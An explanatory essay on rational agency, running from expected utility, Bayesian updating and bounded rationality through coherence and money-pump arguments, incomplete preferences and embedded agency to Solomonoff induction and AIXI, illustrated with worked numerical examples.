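# The ideal of rational agency and how bounded agents, including the human brain, approximate it

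## What an ideal of rational agency is and what bounds real agents

An agent is a system that takes in observations, chooses actions, and can be described as pursuing goals. People, other animals and chess programs are all agents. An ideal of rational agency is a standard of perfect reasoning and choice against which to measure them. Most proposed ideals describe an agent that no brain or computer could be, because real agents are bounded, meaning they have limited time, memory, energy and information. Economists, statisticians, philosophers and cognitive scientists have all written about how bounded agents relate to the ideals. Since the 2010s, researchers in a small field called agent foundations have worked on the ideals themselves.

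### A decision in numbers

The most widely used ideal represents beliefs and values as numbers. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true), and the credences an agent holds before it sees any evidence make up its prior. Utility measures how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. The ideal agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

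In *The Measurement of Belief*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes gives the example of a distributor who must decide how many loaves to buy without knowing whether it will rain.

| Purchase | Payoff if it rains | Payoff if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 700 loaves | $21.00 | $21.00 |
| 800 loaves | $19.00 | $24.00 |
| 900 loaves | $17.00 | $26.50 |

Suppose the distributor cares only about money, values every dollar equally and has a prior credence of 0.3 in rain. Buying 700 loaves is worth $21.00 whatever happens. Buying 800 is worth 0.3 × 19 + 0.7 × 24 = $22.50. Buying 900 is worth 0.3 × 17 + 0.7 × 26.50 = $23.65, so the ideal distributor buys 900.

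Now let a forecast of rain arrive, from a forecaster who predicts rain before 80% of wet days and before 20% of dry ones. Bayes' rule gives the new credence:

P(rain | forecast) = P(forecast | rain) × P(rain) / P(forecast)

The numerator is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The denominator adds the false alarms, 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, for a total of 0.38. The credence in rain therefore rises to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. The value of 900 loaves falls to $20.50 and that of 800 to $20.84, and the distributor should now buy 700.

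Three questions about this distributor are easy to confuse. The first is what a perfect agent would do, a normative question that the arithmetic above answers for one ideal. The second is what happens in a real distributor's brain, a descriptive question that only observation and experiment can settle. The third is how the brain relates to the ideal. People often say that the brain "approximates" the ideal, but it is not obvious what they mean by this.

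Arithmetic shows why the normative and descriptive questions need separate answers. A standard can be correct even if it is a bad description of how people reason and bad advice for them to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* points out that Peano's axioms set the standard for correct addition, but nobody teaches children to add by reciting them, and they do not describe what happens in a child's head. A psychologist who studies how children add still relies on the axioms, because without some standard the psychologist could not tell whether a child was adding the numerals or, for instance, stringing them together.

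### Simon and the kinds of bound

The modern study of bounded agents begins with the economist Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he set out to replace the "economic man" of traditional economic theory, who knows the relevant facts, has stable preferences and can calculate which option ranks highest. Simon wanted a kind of rationality that real organisms could manage, given what they can find out and compute. The name "bounded rationality" followed in 1957. He treated limits on thinking as constraints of the same sort as limits on running speed, and wrote that part of an organism's "environment" may in that sense lie inside its own skin. An animal cannot base a choice on a calculation it is unable to perform, just as it cannot choose to run faster than its legs allow.

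Limits on computation are the most dramatic. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal lines of play. By looking only for clearly won positions and then checking the opponent's replies, he cut the number of lines to examine to fewer than 100. This was a rough trial on two positions, but the gap is so large that the details hardly matter. Checking even a modest set of beliefs for consistency can also require too much computation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's example of a person with 140 logically independent beliefs. Comparing them two at a time would take only 9,730 checks, but three beliefs can conflict even when every pair is consistent. A full check by brute force must go through all 2¹⁴⁰ combinations of true and false, about 1.4 × 10⁴², which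 would take a very fast supercomputer some 20 billion years.

Memory is a tighter limit in people than in machines. George Miller argued in 1956 that human short-term memory holds about seven items, and later work has put the figure nearer four. Grouping items into meaningful chunks lets people hold more, but the limit remains. People are also limited in the information they can take in. Their eyes register only wavelengths between roughly 400 and 700 nanometres, and see fine detail only in a small central patch of the visual field.

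These bounds relate to the ideal in different ways. The theory uses credences to handle missing information, so the distributor can be ideally rational without knowing tomorrow's weather. It makes no such allowance for limited memory or computing time. A further bound, that an agent is part of the world it reasons about, differs from both.

### Betting on a digit of pi

Logical omniscience, the assumption that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes, leaves no room for limited computation. The ordinary rules of probability require it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from arithmetic alone, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. Whenever A implies B, probability theory requires the credence in B to be at least as high as the credence in A. The perfect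 reasoner must therefore be as sure about the digit as about 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the same argument applied to its denial forces the credence in the claim down to 0.

Suppose someone without a computer is offered a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. They would sensibly value it at about 10 cents, since there are ten digits and no reason to favour any of them. The theory allows only two valuations, $1 or nothing, and they would have to compute the digit to find out which is correct. The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory, raised this difficulty in 1967, observing that complying with the theory would be wasteful whenever the computation cost more than the prize. He suspected that amending the theory to allow for the cost of thinking would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

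The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys several repairs. The mathematician I. J. Good imagined an accomplice who knows the digit and holds back part of the information, so that one can be coherently uncertain about what the accomplice knows. This preserves the mathematics by changing what the uncertainty is about. Another approach is to keep omniscience as the standard and measure how far a reasoner's credences fall short of it. A third is to enforce the rule about implications only once the reasoner has proved the implication. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open what the credence should be before the proof, which is what the bettor wanted to know.

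The digit is a simple example of a very common problem. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a reasoner who knows exactly which complicated machine is inside a box but still cannot tell where a ball dropped into it will come out. Anyone working out the consequences of a plan is in much the same position. More thinking helps with this kind of uncertainty but more observation does not, which is the reverse of the distributor's uncertainty about the weather.

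### Marr's levels, and what "approximates" might mean

Even if no brain can carry out the ideal calculation, it might still do something related to it. The usual vocabulary for describing that relationship comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who had worked on the cerebellum and grown dissatisfied with explanations built up from single cells. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision* (1982), Marr imagined that someone had found a cell that fired only at the sight of one's grandmother. The discovery would show that such a cell existed, but not why it existed or how to build one. Marr also compared studying neurons alone to trying to understand flight by studying only feathers.

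Marr proposed three levels of analysis. The computational level covers what problem a system solves and why that is the right problem. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that lead from one to the other. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. In an adding machine, addition belongs to the first level, the choice of Arabic or binary numerals to the second, and the gears or circuits to the third.

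In *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* (2015), William Bechtel and Oron Shagrir illustrate the importance of the "why" with the brain circuit that holds the eyes in position. The circuit integrates, in the calculus sense, signals about eye velocity to produce signals about eye position. Integration is the right operation because the position of an eye is the integral of its velocity. Some philosophers of science doubt that the levels are as separate as Marr made them, and prefer a single account of the mechanism that combines them. The distinction is still useful here because two systems can agree at one level and differ at the next.

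The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists three ways to try to choose the option with the highest expected value: compute each option's expected value, pick whatever pays best in the likeliest outcome, or imagine a few outcomes and average the payoffs. In the loaves example, a distributor who considers only the likeliest outcome buys 900 loaves when rain is improbable and 700 when it is probable. This matches the ideal purchase except when the credence in rain is between 0.5 and 0.6, where it lowers the expected payoff by at most 75 cents. A distributor who instead imagines three random days, with the original 0.3 credence in rain, buys the correct 900 loaves about 78% of the time and 700 otherwise, which lowers the expected payoff by 57 cents on average.

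Whether these shortcuts approximate the ideal depends on whether we compare the money lost, the choices made or the steps taken, and on how close a match we require. Both come fairly close in money lost, but the sampler makes the wrong choice more than a fifth of the time. The likeliest-outcome rule has no steps in common with the ideal calculation, since it never multiplies or adds.

According to Bechtel and Shagrir, Marr's theories describe the function that a system actually computes. Models of the mind as a Bayesian reasoner describe the function it should compute. These models rely on the assumption that the brain approximates this function, which needs separate evidence. Simon was more cautious, calling human rationality at best "an extremely crude and simplified approximation". He added that the shortcuts organisms use may not be the best they could manage with the computing power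 they have.

"Approximate" also has a normative use, as when a philosopher says that people ought to come as close to the ideal as they can. Defenders compare the ideal to frictionless motion, which physicists study first. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that physicists later add friction back and get a better theory, whereas many philosophers treat their conclusions about ideal agents as final. It is also unclear whether a being that has every conclusion available at once reasons at all.

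### Agent foundations and the agent inside its world

Agent foundations developed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced a research programme written by Soares and Fallenstein. In July 2016 MIRI renamed the programme "Agent Foundations", partly to distinguish it from a second agenda the institute was starting. Soares and Fallenstein were concerned with the safety of future AI systems more capable than people. They argued that to be confident such a system would behave well in untested situations, one needs to know precisely what problem it is supposed to solve.

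Soares and Fallenstein wanted an account of intelligence in general similar to Claude Shannon's account of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal solution, a search through the tree of all possible continuations. No one can build the whole tree, but the idea explains what practical chess programs are designed to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein granted that application has come before theory in many cases, and claimed only that some of the theory should come first where mistakes can kill people. Their topics included decision theory, reasoning under logical uncertainty, and how an agent could trust a successor more intelligent than itself.

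*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is part of the real world. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it. Because she is made of the same stuff as everything else, she can alter herself, and other things can contain copies of her. Standard theories of rationality, including AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learner, describe agents like Alexei.

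A puzzle about two banknotes suggests that Emmy can't just use Alexei's methods with less computation. An agent may take $5 or $10 and cares only about money. It knows its own program and decides by searching for proofs. If it can prove the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0", it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. If a proof exists, the agent finds it and takes the $5, which makes the first half of the sentence true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the $10, and in logic a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. The agent can therefore prove that if the sentence has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, any system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence itself. So the proof exists, and an agent that searches long enough will find it and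 take the $5.

More computing power does not fix this error, because the agent makes it only if it searches for long enough. People take the $10 without difficulty, which Demski and Garrabrant read as a sign that human decision-making does something the formal theories don't yet capture. If they are right, at least part of what Emmy has to do should not be judged by how closely she approximates Alexei.

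There are five main accounts of the ideal. In the oldest, an ideal agent maximises expected utility, and in the most ambitious version it starts from a prior over every computable world. A more modest account requires that no efficient betting strategy can exploit the agent's credences without limit. Learning theorists ask for low regret, where regret is how much less reward an agent gets than the best policy in some comparison class would have. Some of them ask for this even when the agent's hypotheses don't include the true world. Under bounded optimality, the ideal is the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment. The last account treats a mind as a coalition of parts, or a web of beliefs, that are only partly consistent with one another, rather than as a single unified agent.

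## Expected utility maximisation and the coherence arguments for it

The distributor's arithmetic does not show why a perfect agent should maximise expected utility. A distributor who looked only at the worst case would buy 700 loaves every day and always take at least $21, and it is not obvious that this is a mistake. The classical case for expected utility starts from preferences instead of numbers. If an agent's preferences are consistent in a few simple ways, it chooses as an expected utility maximiser would, whatever goes on inside it. Coherence arguments add a reason to be consistent. An inconsistent agent will accept a series of trades that are each agreeable on their own but together leave it with a loss it could have avoided.

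### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about preferences among lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure thing is a lottery with one outcome. The theorem has four axioms. Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z. Continuity rules out outcomes of infinite value. It requires that if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to another such gamble. Independence requires that an agent who prefers X to Y still prefers X when both come with the same chance of getting Z instead.

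An agent that satisfies all four behaves as if it had a utility function. As Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states the result, there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M exactly when

Σ L(ω) u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω) u(ω),

where L(ω) is the probability that L gives to the outcome ω. The numbers are unique except for the choice of scale. Multiplying them all by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them all, changes no preference.

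The distributor's payoffs can illustrate how utilities are assigned. We give the best payoff, $26.50, a utility of 1 and the worst, $17, a utility of 0. The utility of $21 is the probability p at which the distributor would be indifferent between $21 for certain and a gamble that pays $26.50 with probability p and $17 otherwise. The axioms guarantee that such a p exists. Independence then lets us replace every outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble, which reduces the lottery to a single gamble between the best and worst payoffs. The probability of the best payoff in that gamble is the lottery's expected utility.

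Suppose the distributor answers 0.75. With a 0.7 chance of dry weather, 900 loaves have an expected utility of 0.7, so the distributor prefers the certain $21 from 700 loaves. Someone who valued every dollar equally would have answered 0.42. The theorem therefore permits caution about money, but not the rule of looking only at the worst case. It takes the probabilities as given, but Savage later proved a version that derives both an agent's credences and its utilities from its preferences.

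### Money pumps and Dutch books

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) begins a defence of the axioms with the example of an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The academic prefers A to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), and B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C), because in each case the added prestige is worth more than the extra $500. But the academic prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the difference in prestige.

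Suppose the dean charges $1 for each change of contract. The academic pays to exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A. The academic now holds the original contract and is $3 poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

An academic who knew the dean's plan would stop at C, so this simple pump works only on people who don't look ahead. Gustafsson's version works on people who do. The dean announces in advance three offers that will be made one at a time, of which the academic may accept one: keep A for a fee of $1, switch to B for free, or switch to C for free. An academic who refuses all three keeps A and pays nothing. Reasoning backwards, the academic sees that they would accept the last offer, because they prefer C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A less $1. If the academic prefers A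 to B by more than a dollar, they accept the first offer and pay $1 for a contract they could have kept for free.

A Dutch book exploits inconsistent credences in a similar way. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and also 0.6 that it won't. The agent will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. The pair costs $1.20 and exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. If both credences were 0.4, a bookmaker could buy the two tickets from the agent for 80 cents and collect $1. A bookmaker can't guarantee a profit this way against an agent whose credences obey the rules of probability.

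Bookmakers can also exploit an agent whose credences change incoherently over time. Suppose its credence in rain is 0.6 today, but the credences it would hold after tomorrow's possible forecasts average 0.5. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) gives the largest certain loss as a fraction D/(1 + D) of the agent's starting wealth, where D is the distance between the two predictions. Here D is 0.1, so the largest certain loss is about 9%. This loss is not evidence that either prediction is inaccurate, and a coherent agent's predictions can still be wrong every day.

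### From exploitation to the axioms

The coherence argument combines these examples with the theorem. Someone could exploit any agent that violates an axiom, but no one could exploit an ideal agent, so an ideal agent satisfies the axioms. By the theorem, it therefore maximises expected utility.

Philosophers such as Gustafsson treat the claim that no one could exploit an ideal agent as one about what rationality requires. Losing money to someone with inside information is no sign of irrationality, so Gustafsson counts only schemes that the victim knows about in full beforehand. Researchers concerned with AI have more often predicted that sufficiently advanced systems will satisfy the axioms. The usual reason, given by Levine, is that competition may weed out agents that lose money in cycles. This is plausible for weaknesses that competitors often find, but it gives much less reason to expect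 an agent to satisfy the axioms everywhere, since competition does not select against inconsistencies that never cause losses.

The claim that someone could exploit every violator is harder to defend, and the difficulty varies with the axiom. Gustafsson describes someone who violates independence by preferring a certain $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Many people have preferences like these, which the economist Maurice Allais made famous. No utility function fits them, because if winning nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires $1 million to have more than half the utility of $3 million, and the second requires it to have less than half.

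Someone can exploit this person by giving them a ticket that depends on a die roll. A roll of 1 to 4 gives them a coin flip for $3 million, and any other roll gives them nothing. They know that after a roll of 1 to 4 they will be offered $1 million in place of the coin flip, and that they will accept. Keeping the ticket therefore amounts to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which they like less than the ticket without the later offer. So they pay a small fee now to prevent the offer, although they could have kept the same gamble for free by turning the offer down.

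One objection is that this person could resolve in advance to turn the offer down. Gustafsson answers with decision-tree separability, the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what can still happen, not on options the agent has already passed up. Under this principle, earlier plans are irrelevant once the die has shown a 3, and this person prefers the million. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* and *On Money-Pump Arguments* both argue against the principle, and the latter defends agents that choose the best overall policy in advance and then stick to it. Scott Garrabrant's separate argument against independence concerns agents made up of several parties.

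Continuity has the weakest support. Someone may prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, yet refuse any risk of death, however small, for a second bar. Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump against this person. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that designers should sometimes want AI systems to have such preferences. In the paper's model, an AI system can be both useful and willing to shut down if obeying a shutdown instruction takes absolute priority over its other tasks, a priority that no finite utility can express.

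### The incompleteness objection

The best-known attack on the coherence argument concerns completeness. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) examined the results that writers on AI had cited as proof that an agent must maximise expected utility or accept avoidable losses, and found that none proves it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem assume the axioms and do not involve losses. Dutch book results do involve losses, but they constrain credences, not preferences. The complete class theorem, a result from statistics, comes closest. It shows that if a policy does not maximise expected utility for any set of probabilities, some alternative is better in at least one situation and worse in none. But the theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

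Completeness is a substantial assumption because someone can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who is indifferent would choose the egg if it came with an extra dollar. Someone who can't compare the two may still have no preference when the dollar is added, and then has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes completeness as more a mathematical convenience than a principle of rationality, and economists have studied theories without it since the 1960s.

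A money pump against an agent with preferential gaps would start with the agent holding the egg. The agent exchanges the egg for the album, then the album for the egg less a dollar. Each trade is permissible because the agent prefers neither option to the other, but together they leave it having paid a dollar for its own egg. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid the loss by following a simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg, it will not accept the egg less a dollar, and it keeps the album.

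The policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences if the agent looks ahead and its strict preferences are transitive. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy rules out B if B is worse than A. This would go against the agent's preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, both would be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have taken A.

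Gustafsson's more elaborate money pump is meant to be inescapable. The agent holds the egg and hears four offers in turn: the egg less $1, the egg less $2, the album, and the album less $1. If it refuses them all, it keeps the egg. It might accept the last offer, so it would take the album at the third to avoid ending up with the album less $1. At the second offer, it might therefore end up with either the egg less $2 or the album. To avoid the risk of the egg less $2, it accepts the first offer and pays $1. An agent with Thornley's policy can safely refuse all four offers and keep the egg, because it knows that once it has refused the album, it will also refuse the album less $1.

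Gustafsson would object that this again breaks separability, by letting a lost option influence a later choice. But the agent with a gap can break separability without giving up anything it prefers. The academic with cyclic preferences can keep A for free only by refusing C at the last offer, despite preferring it, and the person with the ticket must refuse a million dollars they would rather have. Money pumps are therefore a reasonable argument against cyclic preferences but a much weaker one against incomplete preferences. Dropping completeness also weakens the rest of the argument, because Gustafsson's pumps for full transitivity and for the version of independence that the theorem needs both assume completeness.

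In the comments on Thornley's post, some critics thought it perverse to deny that there are coherence theorems when so many theorems concern coherence, but this is a dispute about a name. Charlie Steiner argued that an agent that never goes back on its past choices will, after enough of them, look from outside as if it had complete preferences all along. Another commenter answered that when an agent gives up the egg and then refuses the egg minus a dollar, an observer learns little about what it would do if that were the first choice it faced. A further objection was that the policy takes memory, since the agent has to keep track of what it has turned down, and a bounded agent might have better uses for that memory.

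More recent work has mostly favoured incomplete preferences. van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, studied arguments like the one about the extra dollar and concluded that incompleteness need not be an obstacle to rational choice. Benavoli and colleagues identify a practical problem with assuming completeness. Companies train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, but don't let people say that two answers are incomparable. People forced to choose between such answers may choose differently next time, and a system trained on their choices will treat the inconsistency as irrational.

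### What counts as an outcome

Even if all the axioms hold, the theorem yields no predictions until someone specifies the outcomes. Thornley imagines an agent that pays to exchange vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. This is a money pump if the agent cares about flavours, but the agent may be getting exactly what it wants if it cares about sequences of trades.

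We can use the same move to excuse any behaviour. If we assign a utility of 1 to the complete history of everything an agent does and 0 to every other possible history, the agent maximises utility perfectly, and so does a rock if we score its history the same way. The triviality objection is that if outcomes can be whole histories, every system satisfies the theorem and none is ever exploited.

Gustafsson solves this by counting two outcomes as different only when it can be rational to prefer one to the other. The academic cannot then escape the pump by claiming to dislike "A, when I might have had it for less". This saves the argument, but it requires a judgement about what it is rational to care about, which the axioms were supposed to make unnecessary. People make that judgement all the time, usually without trouble. We assume that the distributor cares about money and that the academic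 cares about pay and prestige, and given those assumptions the axioms do rule out some preferences.

Observers can still misread an agent's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes models of foraging animals in which the food on offer now is also a clue to what will be available soon. An animal that gathers food as fast as possible can then make choices that look intransitive to an observer who records only the items of food. Behaviour alone also cannot, in general, separate an agent's goals from its beliefs, as Levine notes. A distributor who always buys 700 loaves may expect rain or may dislike risk.

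### The cost of the answer

The theorem specifies which preferences are consistent with each other, but not how an agent could work them out. Levine considers this a serious drawback because exact maximisation requires searching a space of possible futures that grows exponentially. Suppose the distributor plans ten days of purchases, with three options each day, and lets each day's choice depend on the weather so far. The distributor then has 1,023 situations to plan for and 3¹⁰²³ possible plans, or about 10⁴⁸⁸. Reasoning backwards from the last day avoids listing the plans, but the number of situations still doubles with every extra day, and a 30-day plan has more than a billion.

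Gustafsson replies to the related worry that no one could hold a ranking of every pair of options in their head. A calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum, and completeness likewise requires only a procedure that would produce a ranking when needed. This reply doesn't address the time the procedure would take. One commenter on Thornley's post reported that people give inconsistent answers when asked to score options, and that producing consistent scores takes so much work that it is worth doing only for large projects. Another commenter used to flip a coin whenever the difference between the likely outcomes was too small to justify the effort of thinking a decision through. Both accept some incoherence because removing it would take more effort than it saves.

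The same problem affects Dutch books. If the digit of π is not a 7, the bettor who paid 10 cents for the ticket was certain to lose, so their credence is incoherent by the Dutch book standard. But only someone who has computed the digit can knowingly exploit them, and Gustafsson does not count losses to a better-informed opponent as irrational. Neither the theorem nor the pumps settle whether having done more arithmetic counts as being better informed.

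## The universal Bayesian agent, AIXI

The coherence axioms determine how the distributor must combine a credence of 0.3 in rain with the payoffs, but not whether that credence should be 0.3. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) describes the usual Bayesian position as requiring coherent credences and updating on evidence, while leaving the choice of prior open. The most ambitious account of the ideal specifies a prior that gives some credence to every world a computer program could generate, and more to worlds with shorter programs. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a prior in 1964, and in 2000 Marcus Hutter combined it with expected utility maximisation to define the agent AIXI.

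### Why some prior has to come first

Suppose an unknown rule takes each number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range, and a learner has seen it take 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it takes 0 to 0. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that 19¹⁶ rules fit these observations, and that they are split evenly among the 19 possible answers for 0. One such rule is x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19, which takes 0 to 9. A learner that begins with equal credence in every rule has therefore learned nothing about where the rule takes 0, and seeing where it takes the other numbers would not help.

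Experience with earlier problems doesn't help either, because learning which kinds of rule are common is another learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it. Any learner that does better than chance must start with a bias it did not get from data.

### Solomonoff's prior

Solomonoff's learner predicts a sequence of bits, each 0 or 1, one at a time. To define its prior, take a computer that can run any program, known as the reference machine, and feed it coin tosses as its program. The prior probability of a string x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

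M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum covers every input p that makes the machine print x, cut off as soon as x is complete, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, because it takes one more lucky toss to hit on it.

Up to a constant factor, this prior is also a mixture, or weighted average, of hypotheses: ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x). Each hypothesis ν assigns a probability to every string, so hypotheses can involve chance. The weight w(ν) is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν.

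Suppose there are only two hypotheses. The shorter takes 10 bits to write and treats every bit of the sequence as a fair coin toss. The longer takes 15 bits and predicts every bit with certainty. Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹⁵, so the odds start at 32 to 1 in favour of the shorter. Each correct prediction by the longer hypothesis halves those odds, because it gave the bit a probability of 1 and the shorter gave it 1/2.

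| Bits seen, all as the longer hypothesis predicts | Odds, shorter to longer | Mixture's credence that the longer hypothesis has the next bit right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 to 1 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 4 to 1 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1 to 32 | 0.98 |

A single wrong prediction would eliminate the longer hypothesis at once.

The central theorem limits the mixture's total expected error. The error at each step is the sum, over the possible next bits, of the squared difference between the true probability and the mixture's. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) gives the bound in this form: if the true hypothesis has prior weight w, the expected total is at most (ln 2) × log₂(1/w). For a 15-bit hypothesis under Solomonoff's prior, this is about 10.4, however long the sequence. In the two-hypothesis example, the longer hypothesis starts with a credence of 1/33,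 so the bound is 3.5, and the actual total is about 2.1. Since the total is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero.

In the proof, the true hypothesis contributes one term with weight w to the mixture and no term is negative, so the mixture assigns every string at least w times its true probability. A predictor's surprisal is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to what happened. So the mixture's total surprisal exceeds the true hypothesis's by at most log₂(1/w) bits, and the squared error is at most ln 2 times the expected excess.

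The bound on surprise holds for every hypothesis in the mixture, true or not, and on every sequence, including those that no program generates. Sterkenburg therefore distinguishes the claim that the mixture converges on the truth, which requires realizability (the truth is among its hypotheses), from the claim that it does about as well as any computable predictor, which requires no assumption about nature. The second claim leaves out only uncomputable predictors, which no one could build.

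### The case for short programs

It is less clear why length should matter. Any prior favors simplicity in some language, because one can always design a code that gives the most likely strings the shortest descriptions. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore argue that short programs are the accessible ones, meaning those a learner could acquire, rather than that they are simple in an absolute sense.

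Their version of Solomonoff's predictor gives the reference machine access to everything the learner already knows, such as a snapshot of the web. A short program can then fetch long items such as the text of *Hamlet* or a trained neural network. If a predictor still needs a long program, its code may contain something the learner has no access to, such as next year's sports results. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a rival can beat this version by at most the amount of extra information about the data in the rival's code, plus a constant, and that no small program can create such information.

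This is the best argument for the universal prior. It guarantees that no predictor the learner considers would have done much better, though the learner's predictions may still be poor if the world is unpredictable. The guarantee assumes unlimited computing time and covers only prediction.

### AIXI's action rule

A predictor's guesses do not affect what it sees next, but an agent's actions do. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, describes AIXI as interacting with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. The hypotheses are now programs q that read the actions and print the percepts. If AIXI's life lasts m cycles, its action in cycle t is

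aₜ = argmax_{aₜ} Σ_{eₜ} max_{aₜ₊₁} Σ_{eₜ₊₁} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{eₘ} (rₜ + … + rₘ) Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the last sum covers the programs that print e₁ … eₘ when they read a₁ … aₘ.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The sum over q gives the weight of one complete history, past and future. Programs that contradict a percept AIXI has already received drop out of the sum, which has the same effect as Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule would also divide by a constant, but that never changes which action is best. The bracket adds up the future rewards in that history. Each Σ over a percept averages over the possible percepts, which AIXI can't control, and each max selects the best action given the percepts up to that point. The argmax at the front returns the best first action.

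Suppose AIXI has two buttons, and only two programs fit its history so far, one of 10 bits and one of 15. The left button gives a reward of 1 under both programs. The right button gives a reward of 0 under the 10-bit program and 20 under the 15-bit program. In units of 2⁻¹⁵, the 10-bit program has a weight of 32 and the 15-bit program has a weight of 1.

With one cycle left, the left button is worth 32 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 33 and the right is worth 32 × 0 + 1 × 20 = 20, so AIXI presses left. With two cycles left, the best plan that starts with the left button is to press it twice, which is worth 66. Pressing right first reveals which world AIXI is in. In the 10-bit world it then switches to the left button, which contributes 32 × 1 = 32. In the 15-bit world it presses right again, and the two presses contribute 1 × 40 = 40. The total is 72, so AIXI presses right first. AIXI explores here without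 an explicit rule for exploration, because each later maximisation can use the percepts that earlier actions produced.

### What optimality amounts to

According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected total reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. This follows almost directly from AIXI's definition. It does not mean that AIXI gets the highest reward in every environment.

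A stronger property would be for AIXI's average reward to eventually match that of an agent that knew the true environment from the start. Schmidhuber (2007), in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*, reports Hutter's theorem that a Bayesian agent has this property for a class of environments whenever any agent does. No agent has it for the class of all computable environments. For example, one door might lead to permanent reward and another to permanent misery, while in a second environment the doors are swapped. An agent can't tell beforehand which environment it is in, so whatever it does, it will permanently fall short in one of them.

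*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gave the more damaging result that a bad choice of reference machine can ruin an agent permanently. Defenders of the universal prior had treated this choice as a detail, because any universal machine can imitate any other with a fixed translation program. For a predictor, a bad choice adds a fixed number of bits of surprise, although Sterkenburg stresses that this number can be as large as you like.

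In the button example, suppose the reference machine has a very short program for a world where pressing the right button ends all reward forever. AIXI presses left and receives 1, as this program predicts. It keeps pressing left and never gets evidence against the program, because only pressing the right button could refute it. A predictor cannot get stuck this way, because it sees the next bit whatever it guesses.

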